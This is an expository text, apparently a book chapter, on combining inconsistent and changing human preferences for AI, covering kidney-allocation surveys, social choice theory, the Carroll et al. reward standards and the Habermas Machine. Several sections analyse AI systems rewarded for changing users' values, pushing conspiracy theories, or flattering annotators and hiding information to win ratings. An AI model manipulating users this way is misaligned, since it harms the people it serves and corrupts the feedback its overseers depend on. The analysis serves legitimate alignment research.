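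Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI and humans persuade people in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. People recruited online moved it 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

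The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and reply length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Their advantage therefore seems to come from how much information they can supply.

The shift of 13 points does not prove that the participants were naive, because people who update correctly can also change their minds after a good argument, and the debaters had chosen proposals they expected to argue well. But an AI can quickly find many favourable claims for almost any position, so a long list from an AI is weaker evidence than the same list from someone who had to work to find them. A sophisticated listener would allow for this. The participants instead moved further when they received more claims, which looks closer to naive updating, although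 they may also have learned more.

Each conversation involved only one persuader, so the experiments do not show whether a competing AI would have cancelled the effect. The ratings also combine beliefs and values, so they cannot show which the conversations changed.

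## Kidney allocation surveys: people whose answers are not consistent

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to persuade them and they have learned nothing new. Psychologists and economists attribute much of this to bounded rationality, meaning that people choose with limited time, attention and ability to calculate, so they make errors and contradict themselves. A social choice rule takes one ranking from each person, so its result can depend on which day people answer.

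Some of the best evidence that people answer moral questions inconsistently comes from surveys about kidney allocation. Donor kidneys are scarce, and several research groups have proposed that AI systems help allocate them according to moral judgments learned from the public. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those judgments are stable. Its first study recruited 30 people and analysed answers from 19. Its second recruited 82 and analysed answers from the 52 who completed at least half the questions.

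Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. In the larger study, six of the pairs came up twice per session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs.

Three of the six pairs were easy, and participants gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three hard pairs, 12 to 14 per cent of answers went against the participant's usual choice. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. Only 5 of the 52 participants were consistent on all six pairs.

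Difficulty seems to explain more of the inconsistency than carelessness does. Quick answers were no less stable than slow ones overall, and on the hard pairs the unusual answers took longer (13.7 seconds on average for the pair above, against 9.1 for the usual ones). Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. The closer two patients' scores were, the more often the participant changed their answer, while the number of features that differed mattered little.

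They also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the modelling, since models trained on the answers of a perfectly consistent rule agreed on only 89 per cent.

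Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants changed their response to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. People who took more features into account were less stable. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should probably ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from working out what matters, but both produce the same choices.

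### What people say when they explain their choices

Interviews reveal some of the doubts and changes of mind that people's choices alone don't show. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining it, and six were unsure of their decisions. One participant dismissed a patient's weekly working hours, then used them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter".

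Half of the interviewees used thresholds or similar rules. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Such a person's answers will look erratic under a model that gives every extra dependent the same weight, even if she follows her rule perfectly. So some of the inconsistency that researchers measure with fitted models comes from the models themselves.

Unstable answers can also undermine active learning, a popular way to ask fewer questions, in which an algorithm uses the answers so far to pick the next question that should reveal most. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested it on simulated people, some of whom changed their preferences partway through. When patients had ten features and the change came after 20 or 30 questions, active learning did no better than random questions, and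 sometimes worse, because it kept building on outdated answers. With five features, the better of the two active learning algorithms usually recovered. It also coped well with errors that were most common when the choice was close, but it lost its advantage in most simulations where the weights people gave to the features fluctuated.

People who judge chatbot answers to train language models are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, and preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences, because slight ones were unreliable. For the hard kidney pair, we estimate from its average and spread that two of a person's answers would match about 80 per cent of the time. Part of the difference may be because the annotators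 could also call two answers about equal.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives more extreme cases. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness, and an equivalent request in different technical language at 0. The first annotator probably had no preference to report, since there is little to like or dislike in a greeting. The second presumably had a view about sabotaging reactors, but the wording kept the ratings from reflecting it.

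### Inconsistency as noise

The usual remedy is to assume that each person has fixed values and sometimes slips. In the Boltzmann model, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, the probability that someone chooses option a is

P(a) = e^(βu(a)) / (e^(βu(a)) + e^(βu(b)) + …),

where u(a) is the option's utility, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from reward models. If β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect consistency.

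Suppose giving the kidney to patient A is worth 7 to Marta, giving it to patient B is worth 5, and β is 1. She chooses A with probability e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁵), or 88 per cent. If B were worth only 2, she would choose A 99.3 per cent of the time. These figures are close to those for the hard and easy kidney pairs, so the model captures the main pattern in the surveys, which is that people answer less consistently when the options are nearly equal.

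But the model also assumes that people are always more likely to choose the better option. It would therefore repeat the smart pantry's mistake about its owner's Doritos, and more observations would reinforce the error.

### A large vote removes slips but not bias

Condorcet's jury theorem suggests that individual voters' mistakes can be harmless when many people vote. It applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their errors independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

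In the first column of results below, every voter has an independent 40 per cent chance of error. In the second, we draw voters at random from a population in which 60 per cent share a bias that makes them always choose wrongly and the rest always choose correctly.

| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
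| 1,001 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

A larger vote makes the biased result more certain. The biased voters might, for instance, all be reacting to a form that prints the number of dependents in bold. They would give the same answer in every session, so a consistency test would not detect them. If the unbiased voters are right only 60 per cent of the time, a bias shared by slightly more than one voter in six is enough to make the wrong option win.

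Some evidence suggests that annotators' errors tend to go in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that, in a dataset of ratings of harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half on a 100-point scale. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. This does not prove that the inconsistent annotators were wrong, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look consistent whatever she thinks.

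An organiser who knows about a framing can sometimes cancel its effect by showing opposite versions to different voters. Suppose 60 per cent of voters choose whichever patient the form emphasises, and the other 40 per cent prefer patient A to patient B by 70 to 30. If half the forms emphasise A and half emphasise B, the first group splits evenly, and A wins with 30 + 28 = 58 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues used this method when they shuffled the order of patients and features. It doesn't work for a consideration that most people overlook, because there is no opposite version to show.

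The jury theorem assumes one correct answer for everybody, but people judging kidney patients may have different values. Even independent slips can then change the result if one side slips more often. In the hard pair above, participants chose patient A 52.9 per cent of the time, and 13.6 per cent of answers went against the participant's own usual choice. If both sides slipped equally often, about 54 per cent of participants usually favoured A. If only A's supporters slipped, the share was about 67 per cent, and if only B's did, about 39 per cent. So these totals do not show which patient most participants usually preferred.

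### Why the bias cannot simply be subtracted

If shared bias is the problem, a developer could try to estimate it and correct people's choices for it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows why a developer cannot work out the size of the correction from choices alone. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions, the only part an observer sees.

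Marta, say, always gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life. At least three explanations fit:

1. She values years of life and chooses the best patient by that standard.
2. She values the opposite and always chooses the worst patient by her own standard.
3. She values nothing and follows a fixed rule.

All three predict the same choice for every pair of patients, so asking her more questions does not help to tell them apart. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity because it contains only the product of β and u, which stays the same if we reverse the sign of both. If Marta's utilities were −7 and −5 and her β were −1, she would still choose A 88 per cent of the time, although A would be the worse option for her.

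A preference for simplicity favours explanations that nobody believes. The usual formal measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By this measure, the second explanation is barely more complex than the first, because its program needs only two extra minus signs. The third is simpler than any realistic account of human values and biases, because it just lists what the person does.

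The paper accepts that we know a lot about human psychology besides people's choices. It also notes that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share many assumptions about how values lead to choices. How much would these assumptions settle in the kidney surveys?

We can easily rule out the second explanation. Boerstler and colleagues included a few pairs in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life, to check that participants were paying attention. If we assume that people choose well in such obvious cases, then β must be positive for anyone who picks the other patient.

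The assumptions help much less with ordinary changes of mind. Suppose Marta at first treats a dependent as worth 12 extra years of life, but by the last session counts only the years. In the hard pair, her early answers favour A by 22 to 20, and her late answers favour B by 20 to 10. Research on mental fatigue supports trusting the early answers, while research on how people form preferences supports trusting the late ones. Keswani and colleagues cite both and conclude that choices alone cannot settle which explanation is right, even when researchers follow the same people over time. A developer can use psychology to rule out absurd explanations, but not to choose between the plausible ones.

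*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which people chose in cycles although they fully agreed that preferences should not be cyclic. An AI system that copied these choices would copy a mistake that the people themselves would want to correct. Their principle implies that at least one choice in the cycle is wrong, but not which one. Asking people for their reasons could help identify it, but may also change their opinions, as it did for some of the interviewees.

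### Keeping only what holds in every framing

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to take guidance directly from people's choices, without a theory of what people really want, and only where the choices do not conflict. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner should ignore, such as a default, the wording or the time of the decision. One test is whether the feature would change if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is part of the option, but the time at which I choose the car is an ancillary condition, because I would no longer be the one choosing.

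Under their criterion, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the framing. This relation can't form a cycle as long as she chooses something from every finite set of options. If x were better than y, y better than z and z better than x, she could choose nothing from the set of all three, because the set would contain a better option than each one.

The criterion can remove some cycles. Suppose Marta chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A when all three are available. She never chooses B when A is available, or C when B is available, so the criterion ranks A above B and B above C. She has chosen both A and C when the other was available, so it leaves that pair unranked and does not infer from the other two rankings that A is better than C.

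Inconsistent answers cause a problem when several people have to decide together. Here are three people's rankings of patients A, B and C under two versions of a form. In both versions, everyone ranks wasting the kidney last and always picks the available option they rank highest.

| | Years of life listed first | Dependents listed first | Comparison that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A, B, C | C, A, B | A over B |
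| Jonas | A, B, C | B, C, A | B over C |
| Marta | A, C, B | C, B, A | C over B |

On the first form, everyone prefers A to both other patients, so the Pareto principle leaves only A. On the second, everyone prefers C to A, so the principle rules out A. If we count only comparisons that hold on both forms, each person keeps only one of the three comparisons between patients, and it is a different one for each person. The Pareto principle then rules out only wasting the kidney.

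Bernheim and Rangel allow a planner to discard choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people, which would let more comparisons survive. But someone has to decide which form is confusing. If a person prefers x at the moment of choice but y the day before, they concede that a planner cannot tell from choice patterns alone which preference to trust. They also warn that, across all conceivable situations, inconsistency might make choices "essentially useless as a normative guide".

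Random slips are an even bigger problem for a rule that depends on the word "never". In the larger kidney study, each hard pair came up as many as 20 times, and only 15 participants, fewer than a third, always gave the same answer to the one described above. Someone who picks the better patient 88 per cent of the time has only an 8 per cent chance of doing so 20 times in a row. For someone who picks the better patient 99.3 per cent of the time, the chance is 87 per cent, but the chance that 50 such people all do so is about one in 800. The more often a researcher asks, the fewer comparisons the rule can make, which is the reverse of what happens in Condorcet's theorem. Bernheim and Rangel show that a planner can safely ignore minor departures from standard choice, but the departures in a kidney survey with close calls are not minor.

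### What a rule for boundedly rational people would need

A rule for people like these would need repeated answers from each person, a record of how each question was asked, and a way to answer "I can't decide". Repeating every question would be expensive, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that a small set of repeated items can show how reliable the answers are.

With such data, the rule could treat slips and framing effects separately. It could average a person's answers within each framing, which removes most independent slips if there are enough repeats, and then keep only the comparisons that come out the same way in every framing. This would keep occasional stray answers from affecting Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, but it would not help Ines, Jonas and Marta, because their rankings depend on the form.

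For people whose answers are not consistent, the rule would need assumptions about which answers to trust. These assumptions cannot come from the data, so the people whose preferences are counted should be able to see and dispute them. Any report of the result would also have to show how much it depends on these assumptions. If trusting early answers gives the kidney to patient A and trusting late ones gives it to patient B, announcing only the winner hides that the outcome depended on which answers were trusted.

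Excluding people who answer inconsistently changes whose values count. The most stable participants in Keswani and colleagues' survey tended to use simpler decision models from the start. A rule that relied mainly on their answers would favour people who look at one or two features over people who try to weigh eight. No one has established that filtering annotators this way produces better reward models, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* leaves the question open.

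Finally, the rule would have to work with incomplete preferences, which Arrow's conditions do not allow. If people's reliable comparisons leave three patients unranked, the rule should be able to leave them unranked too. The hospital still has to give the kidney to one of them, so it needs a fair way to choose without a ranking, such as a lottery.

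## AI systems that change what their users want

The people in the kidney surveys changed their answers between sessions even though nobody was trying to change their values. A system that people use every day may change their values more lastingly, and may gain from doing so. Suppose an app fills an hour of Marta's day with either news or short videos. At first, an hour of news is worth 10 to her and an hour of videos is worth 6. After a month of videos, news is worth 4 and videos are worth 12. A month of news would restore her old values.

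The app should show news according to her initial values (10 against 6) and videos according to her later values (12 against 4). If the company asks at the end of the month how much she enjoys the app, she will say 10 after a month of news and 12 after a month of videos. The app therefore gets a higher rating by showing her videos and changing her values.

Videos take longer to overtake news if Marta judges each month by the values she holds when it begins. A year of news then scores 12 × 10 = 120. A year of videos scores 6 for the first month and 12 for each of the other eleven, or 138. The totals are equal after three months, and videos lead from the fourth.

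### A decision process with changing rewards

AI researchers usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the single reward function with a set of them, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule

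T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a changes the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.

Marta favours the policy "always news" in one cognitive state and "always videos" in the other. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. A designer can always turn such a problem back into an ordinary decision process by choosing a formula to combine the reward functions, but the mathematics does not determine which formula to choose.

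In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he scores seeing the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores the theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, using the values Bob holds at each step, leaving him alone totals 30 and showing him the theories every time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

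### Eight standards for judging influence

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards an AI system could follow. The table applies them to Marta, who we assume would keep reading news without the app, and to Derek, whose case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike life as a poet.

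| Standard | Values that score each step | Marta | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | Videos | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Videos | Make him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those the person holds at the start | News | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have held without the system | News | Make him a poet |
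| Myopic reward | Those held at that step, ignoring all later steps | News | Make him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | News | Leave him alone |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold, none of which may prefer inaction | News | Leave him alone |

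Real-time reward is closest to what recommender systems maximise when developers train them on clicks. Maximising it means showing Marta videos and Bob conspiracy theories. It also assumes that 12 points from the later Marta are worth more than 10 from the earlier one, which raises the same difficulty as comparing utilities between different people. Bob could try to protect himself by scoring the theories at −1,000 before he sees them, but once converted he could give them an exaggerated positive score.

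People often judge better in retrospect, which is the argument for using their final values. But this standard gives a system even more incentive to change people, because their original values no longer count. One month of videos is already enough to make changing the user score higher (12 against 10). Carroll and colleagues think RLHF resembles this standard because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get better ratings by flattering them or hiding information. In Derek's case, the assistant stops encouraging him at the last step so that he regains his admiration for poets before he judges his life as a poet.

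An AI that serves its users' initial values can still keep their preferences from changing, or change the users themselves. Serving initial values protects Marta if she starts as a news reader, but if she had started with a taste for videos, the app would keep her watching them and win her back if she drifted towards news. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking her again every month would not solve this, because she would repeat the preference that the app had preserved. Initial values can also give an AI a reason to change someone. Derek admires poets, so the assistant makes him one, and from then on he scores his life at −10 a step.

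Using the values a person would have held without the system allows for natural growth, but not for improvement that the system could help bring about. It doesn't protect Derek either, because without the assistant he would keep his ambition. Using privileged values, such as those a person would hold if she were better informed, requires the designer to know the right values in advance.

A myopic system ignores both the later benefits and the later costs of changing someone. In another of the examples, clickbait pleases a user now but makes her distrust the recommendations afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods. But an app that plans more than three months ahead has an incentive to convert Marta. Carroll and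 colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, real-time reward will favour an irreversible change of values if the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it.

### When the only safe action is none

Carroll and colleagues designed the last two standards in the table to prevent bad influence. ParetoUD (the letters stand for "unambiguous desirability") accepts a policy π only if

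EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ that the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the values of θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other improves on by some values without being worse by others. For Marta, every month of videos costs 4 points by her initial values, so only news passes, which is what she would have read anyway. In Bob's case only inaction passes. This protects people, but a system that can never act is of no use to them.

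Even ParetoUD permits some doubtful influence. Suppose Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, aims for two, and scores his life at −1. If an assistant frightens him about dehydration, he aims for three units and drinks two. Two units are ideal by his initial values and better than one by his frightened values, so ParetoUD permits the scare. But he now scores his life at −5 because he is anxious. ParetoUD does not count this loss because it compares the two policies under one fixed set of values at a time, and the anxiety that comes with each set lowers both policies' scores equally. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess.

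Another example gives a reason to doubt that any formula will do. A fitness app can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her couch. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she is energised, she does, and she then thinks the app should nudge her even when she is tired. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only those numbers can't give the result that the app should nudge Diana but the assistant should leave Bob alone. A designer who wants both results has to add a judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

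An obvious test would be whether the influence consists of accurate information, but a cognitive state mixes beliefs with values. The patient with the bad back, for example, expects operations to succeed 80 per cent of the time, so she values an operation at 8 and exercises at 6. If an assistant showed her a convincing trial in which operations succeeded 50 per cent of the time, she would choose exercises. Judged by her original, mistaken beliefs, that choice loses 2 points, so ParetoUD forbids showing her the trial. The constrained standard also forbids it, because the trial would change how she evaluates the options. Both standards would therefore block evidence that can settle disagreements about facts.

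Carroll and colleagues doubt that any solution is definitively best when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably well without a theory of changing preferences, and AI systems might learn to do the same.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Later work still allows for changing rewards, but looks for a middle ground between letting AI systems influence users freely and having them do nothing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalisation does not solve the problem, since a personalised assistant still treats the user's current preferences as a fixed target. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes treating alignment as a problem of control, in which designers set limits on how a person's preferences may develop under a system's influence.

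Some of the cited evidence comes from social media. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These results show that a platform can affect moods and opinions, but they don't show that a system learned to change people because doing so improved its score.

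Kanwal and Tran's model keeps a person's beliefs separate from her preferences. It divides the preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. The system tries to improve its estimate of her well-being over the whole period, subject to five constraints:

1. The layers of her preferences must not come into too much conflict with each other.
2. At the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
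3. Her preferences must stay within a set distance of those she would have had under a baseline policy.
4. The factual errors that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow.
5. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The fourth constraint would let the assistant show the patient the trial. The second constraint relies on the values a user holds at the end, so it has the same weakness as final reward. Once her values had changed, Marta would score her year of videos at 144 and regret nothing. Protecting her therefore depends mostly on the third constraint.

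That constraint works less well when a person's preferences are close. If we measure distance by adding up the changes in Marta's two values, the full conversion is a change of 12 points. A limit of 5 would rule it out but still allow news at 7.5 and videos at 8.5, where she already prefers videos. Kanwal and Tran also limit the sum of these distances over time, so a lasting change counts more toward the limit than a passing one, even if the person welcomes it. They intend another limit to control the speed of change, but its formula caps the distance from the baseline at each step, so it allows a sudden jump that stays within the cap.

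The choice of baseline also matters. It might be minimal intervention for most apps and a human tutor for a teaching system. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They only sketch their proposal, without experiments, and don't specify how large any of the limits should be.

### How a decision can create its own majority

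Arrow stipulated that the method of choosing cannot change what people value, but when a group makes a series of decisions, each one may change what its members value. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) modelled such a group. Its running example was MoveOn, an online campaigning organisation with more than five million members, whose preferences may change each time it takes up a cause.

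A state in this model is a list of the members' current rankings, and an action is the choice of one alternative. For each member, a transition rule gives the probability of moving from one ranking to another after a given alternative is chosen. A policy picks an alternative for every possible list of rankings, so it is a social choice rule, and designers can require it to satisfy the usual conditions. They also choose a reward, such as one point each time the policy picks a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats each of the others by a majority. The best policy earns the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

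With two alternatives and 100 members, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or lists of rankings, which is more than a million trillion trillion. But if all members change according to the same rule and the reward doesn't depend on who holds which ranking, only the number who favour each alternative matters, which leaves 101 possibilities. Parkes and Procaccia used this symmetry to prove that a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of members, provided that there are few alternatives and few types of member. This remains true if the policy must choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, or must respect the Pareto principle. It also holds if the policy must not be a dictatorship, provided that the starting state is known.

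Suppose the AI system at the reservoir decides every year whether to keep a lake at the edge of the village. Of 100 villagers, 40 want the lake and 60 don't. One type of member in Parkes and Procaccia's illustration has a 50 per cent chance of coming round to an alternative each time the group chooses it, and goes on supporting it after that. Let 40 of the lake's opponents be open-minded in this way. Suppose that the other 60 villagers never change their minds, and that a year without the lake changes nobody. The average number of villagers who get what they want is then:

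| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake every year | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 77.5 | 322.5 |
| No lake | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 300 |

A system that maximises the number of satisfied villagers over five years will overrule the majority in the first year and create the lake. By the second year there is a 99.9 per cent chance that a majority supports the lake. If the system had left the land dry, a majority would have supported that too, so the villagers' later approval cannot show which decision was right.

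A rule that must choose Condorcet winners would prevent this, because 60 villagers oppose the lake at the start. But the condition depends only on the villagers' present rankings. Suppose they are evenly divided at first, with 20 open-minded people on each side, and that years without the lake win people over just as years with it do. The rule may then choose either option, but support for the chosen option will rise to about 60, and the rule will have to keep it from then on.

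Carroll and colleagues raise a related objection to Parkes and Procaccia's model. If the policy is rewarded for consensus, the best policy may begin with decisions that everybody dislikes, because those decisions will make people agree later. The Pareto principle would rule out such decisions, but it would not protect the village's original majority, because 40 people wanted the lake from the start and so the choice was never disliked by everybody.

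Parkes and Procaccia take the transition rules as given, and say that finding them is a difficult problem outside their paper. The decision about the lake depends on those rules. If the yearly chance that a villager comes to like the lake is 10 per cent instead of 50, the lake satisfies about 236 villagers over five years instead of 322.5, and dry land is better. The system could measure the chance by making a lake and observing the villagers, but the lake would itself change their preferences. Ines and Jonas may also disagree about how quickly people grow fond of a lake. Knowing everyone's present preferences would not settle this, because it is a disagreement between world models.

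*Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) replaces the rankings in this kind of model with utilities, so a system can consider how strongly people feel. The system then has to compare how strongly villagers oppose the lake before their preferences change with how strongly they support it afterwards.

### Changing people's values to win

In one case that Parkes and Procaccia consider, the designer has a favourite alternative and is rewarded whenever the group chooses it. In the village, the designer might be the owner of a lakeside hotel. She would not need to tamper with the votes or the voting rule, because a single year with a lake would probably win her the majority.

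Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls this kind of action manipulation, which he defines as anything that alters society's combined values so that the social choice suits whoever did it. Someone can manipulate who counts as a member of society, how the system measures members' values, or how it combines them. He gives the forced assimilation of rivals as an example of altering the values themselves. In his most extreme case, someone kills everybody who holds rival values, so an AI system that follows the values of all living people would then follow the killer's values.

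Baum does not think all manipulation is bad. Ethics research and teaching also change people's values, as group discussion can, and he considers such work vital for progress in moral philosophy and its application to AI. He concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard to distinguish good changes from bad, and that they can't derive it from society's combined values, because the standard affects what those values will be. For example, if the village voted on whether making the lake was manipulation, the 60 opponents might well say yes before it was made, but a year later the 60 supporters might well say no.

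### Past and future selves as a group

Baum's question of who counts also arises within a single life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that people whose values change should treat their past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, each self has utilities that express its values at the time, and the person should decide by a weighted average of those utilities. Pettigrew later suggested that people should agree, both before and after a nudge, that it is good for them. ParetoUD extends this test to long series of actions.

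A weighted average at least makes the compromise explicit and lets every self count. But Harsanyi's theorem, which justifies such averages for groups, assumes that the same individuals exist whichever option society chooses. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI system's actions affect which selves a person will have, so the assumption fails for selves, which is a serious problem for the average.

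Suppose each of Marta's twelve monthly selves scores the whole year, and their scores count equally. If the app shows news, all twelve hold her initial values, and the average score is 120. If it shows videos, the first self scores the year at 72 and the other eleven score it at 144, for an average of 138. Videos get the higher average because showing them makes eleven of the twelve selves like videos.

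We could instead give a fixed weight to each set of values Marta might come to hold, whether or not she ever holds it. If her initial values have weight w, news is worth 10w + 4(1 − w) a month and videos are worth 6w + 12(1 − w), so news wins only if w is above two thirds. At a lower weight, the app would change her values partly for the sake of a self who would never exist if it left her alone. Counting only her present self is the same as using initial reward, which has the lock-in problem. A defender of the average could give less weight to selves that result from improper influence, but would first need to know which influence is improper, and Bob's and Diana's numbers don't show this.

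Carroll and colleagues also ask how a person should set the weights when she makes many decisions, because reassessing them each time could lead to inconsistent plans. If Marta always gives 70 per cent of the weight to her current values, she will choose news in January. But if she is ill for a month and watches only videos, the same rule will lead her to keep watching them in February.

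## Two systems that combine views after reflection: the Habermas Machine and the moral graph

The app in the last section changed Marta's values without asking her. People also change their views by discussing a question or thinking about what matters to them, and they often regard the result as an improvement. This is a reason to combine their views after they reflect rather than before. Two research groups have built systems that use a language model to prompt reflection and then combine what people say.

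### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, described an AI mediator built mainly at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants never talk to each other. Like a mediator who goes from room to room, the machine deals with each person privately and then proposes a statement that the whole group might accept. A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

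1. Each person writes an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the 16 statements.
4. A voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners.
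5. Participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person writes a private critique of the chosen statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which participants rank again.
7. Participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares two options by the strongest chain of majorities from each to the other. A chain's strength is the number of votes behind its smallest majority. In the opening section's election with 23 voters, A beats B with 12 votes, B beats C with 13, and C beats A with 15. B's strongest chain to A runs through C and has a strength of 13, while A's chain to B has a strength of 12. B's chain to C also has a strength of 13, while C's chain to B runs through A and has a strength of 12, so B wins.

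This method suits a language model that writes many similar statements, because near-copies of a statement do not split its vote or give it an advantage. The Borda count inside a reward model lacks this protection, as the example with the clumsy paraphrase showed. But participants see only statements that have already won a predicted vote. If the smaller model wrongly predicts how someone with unusual views would rank the statements, she may never see the one she would have ranked first.

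### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement that their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants agreed with them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length.

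The mediators were not professionals. This experiment also left out the critiques, so it compared only first statements. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

The critiques did help. In three other cohorts totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time. They might have liked it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers gave another cohort some revised statements from a version of the machine without access to the critiques. Participants ranked the statements based on their critiques higher.

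Critiques also gave minorities more influence. Tessler and colleagues estimated where each text stood between agreement and disagreement, and how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the initial statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

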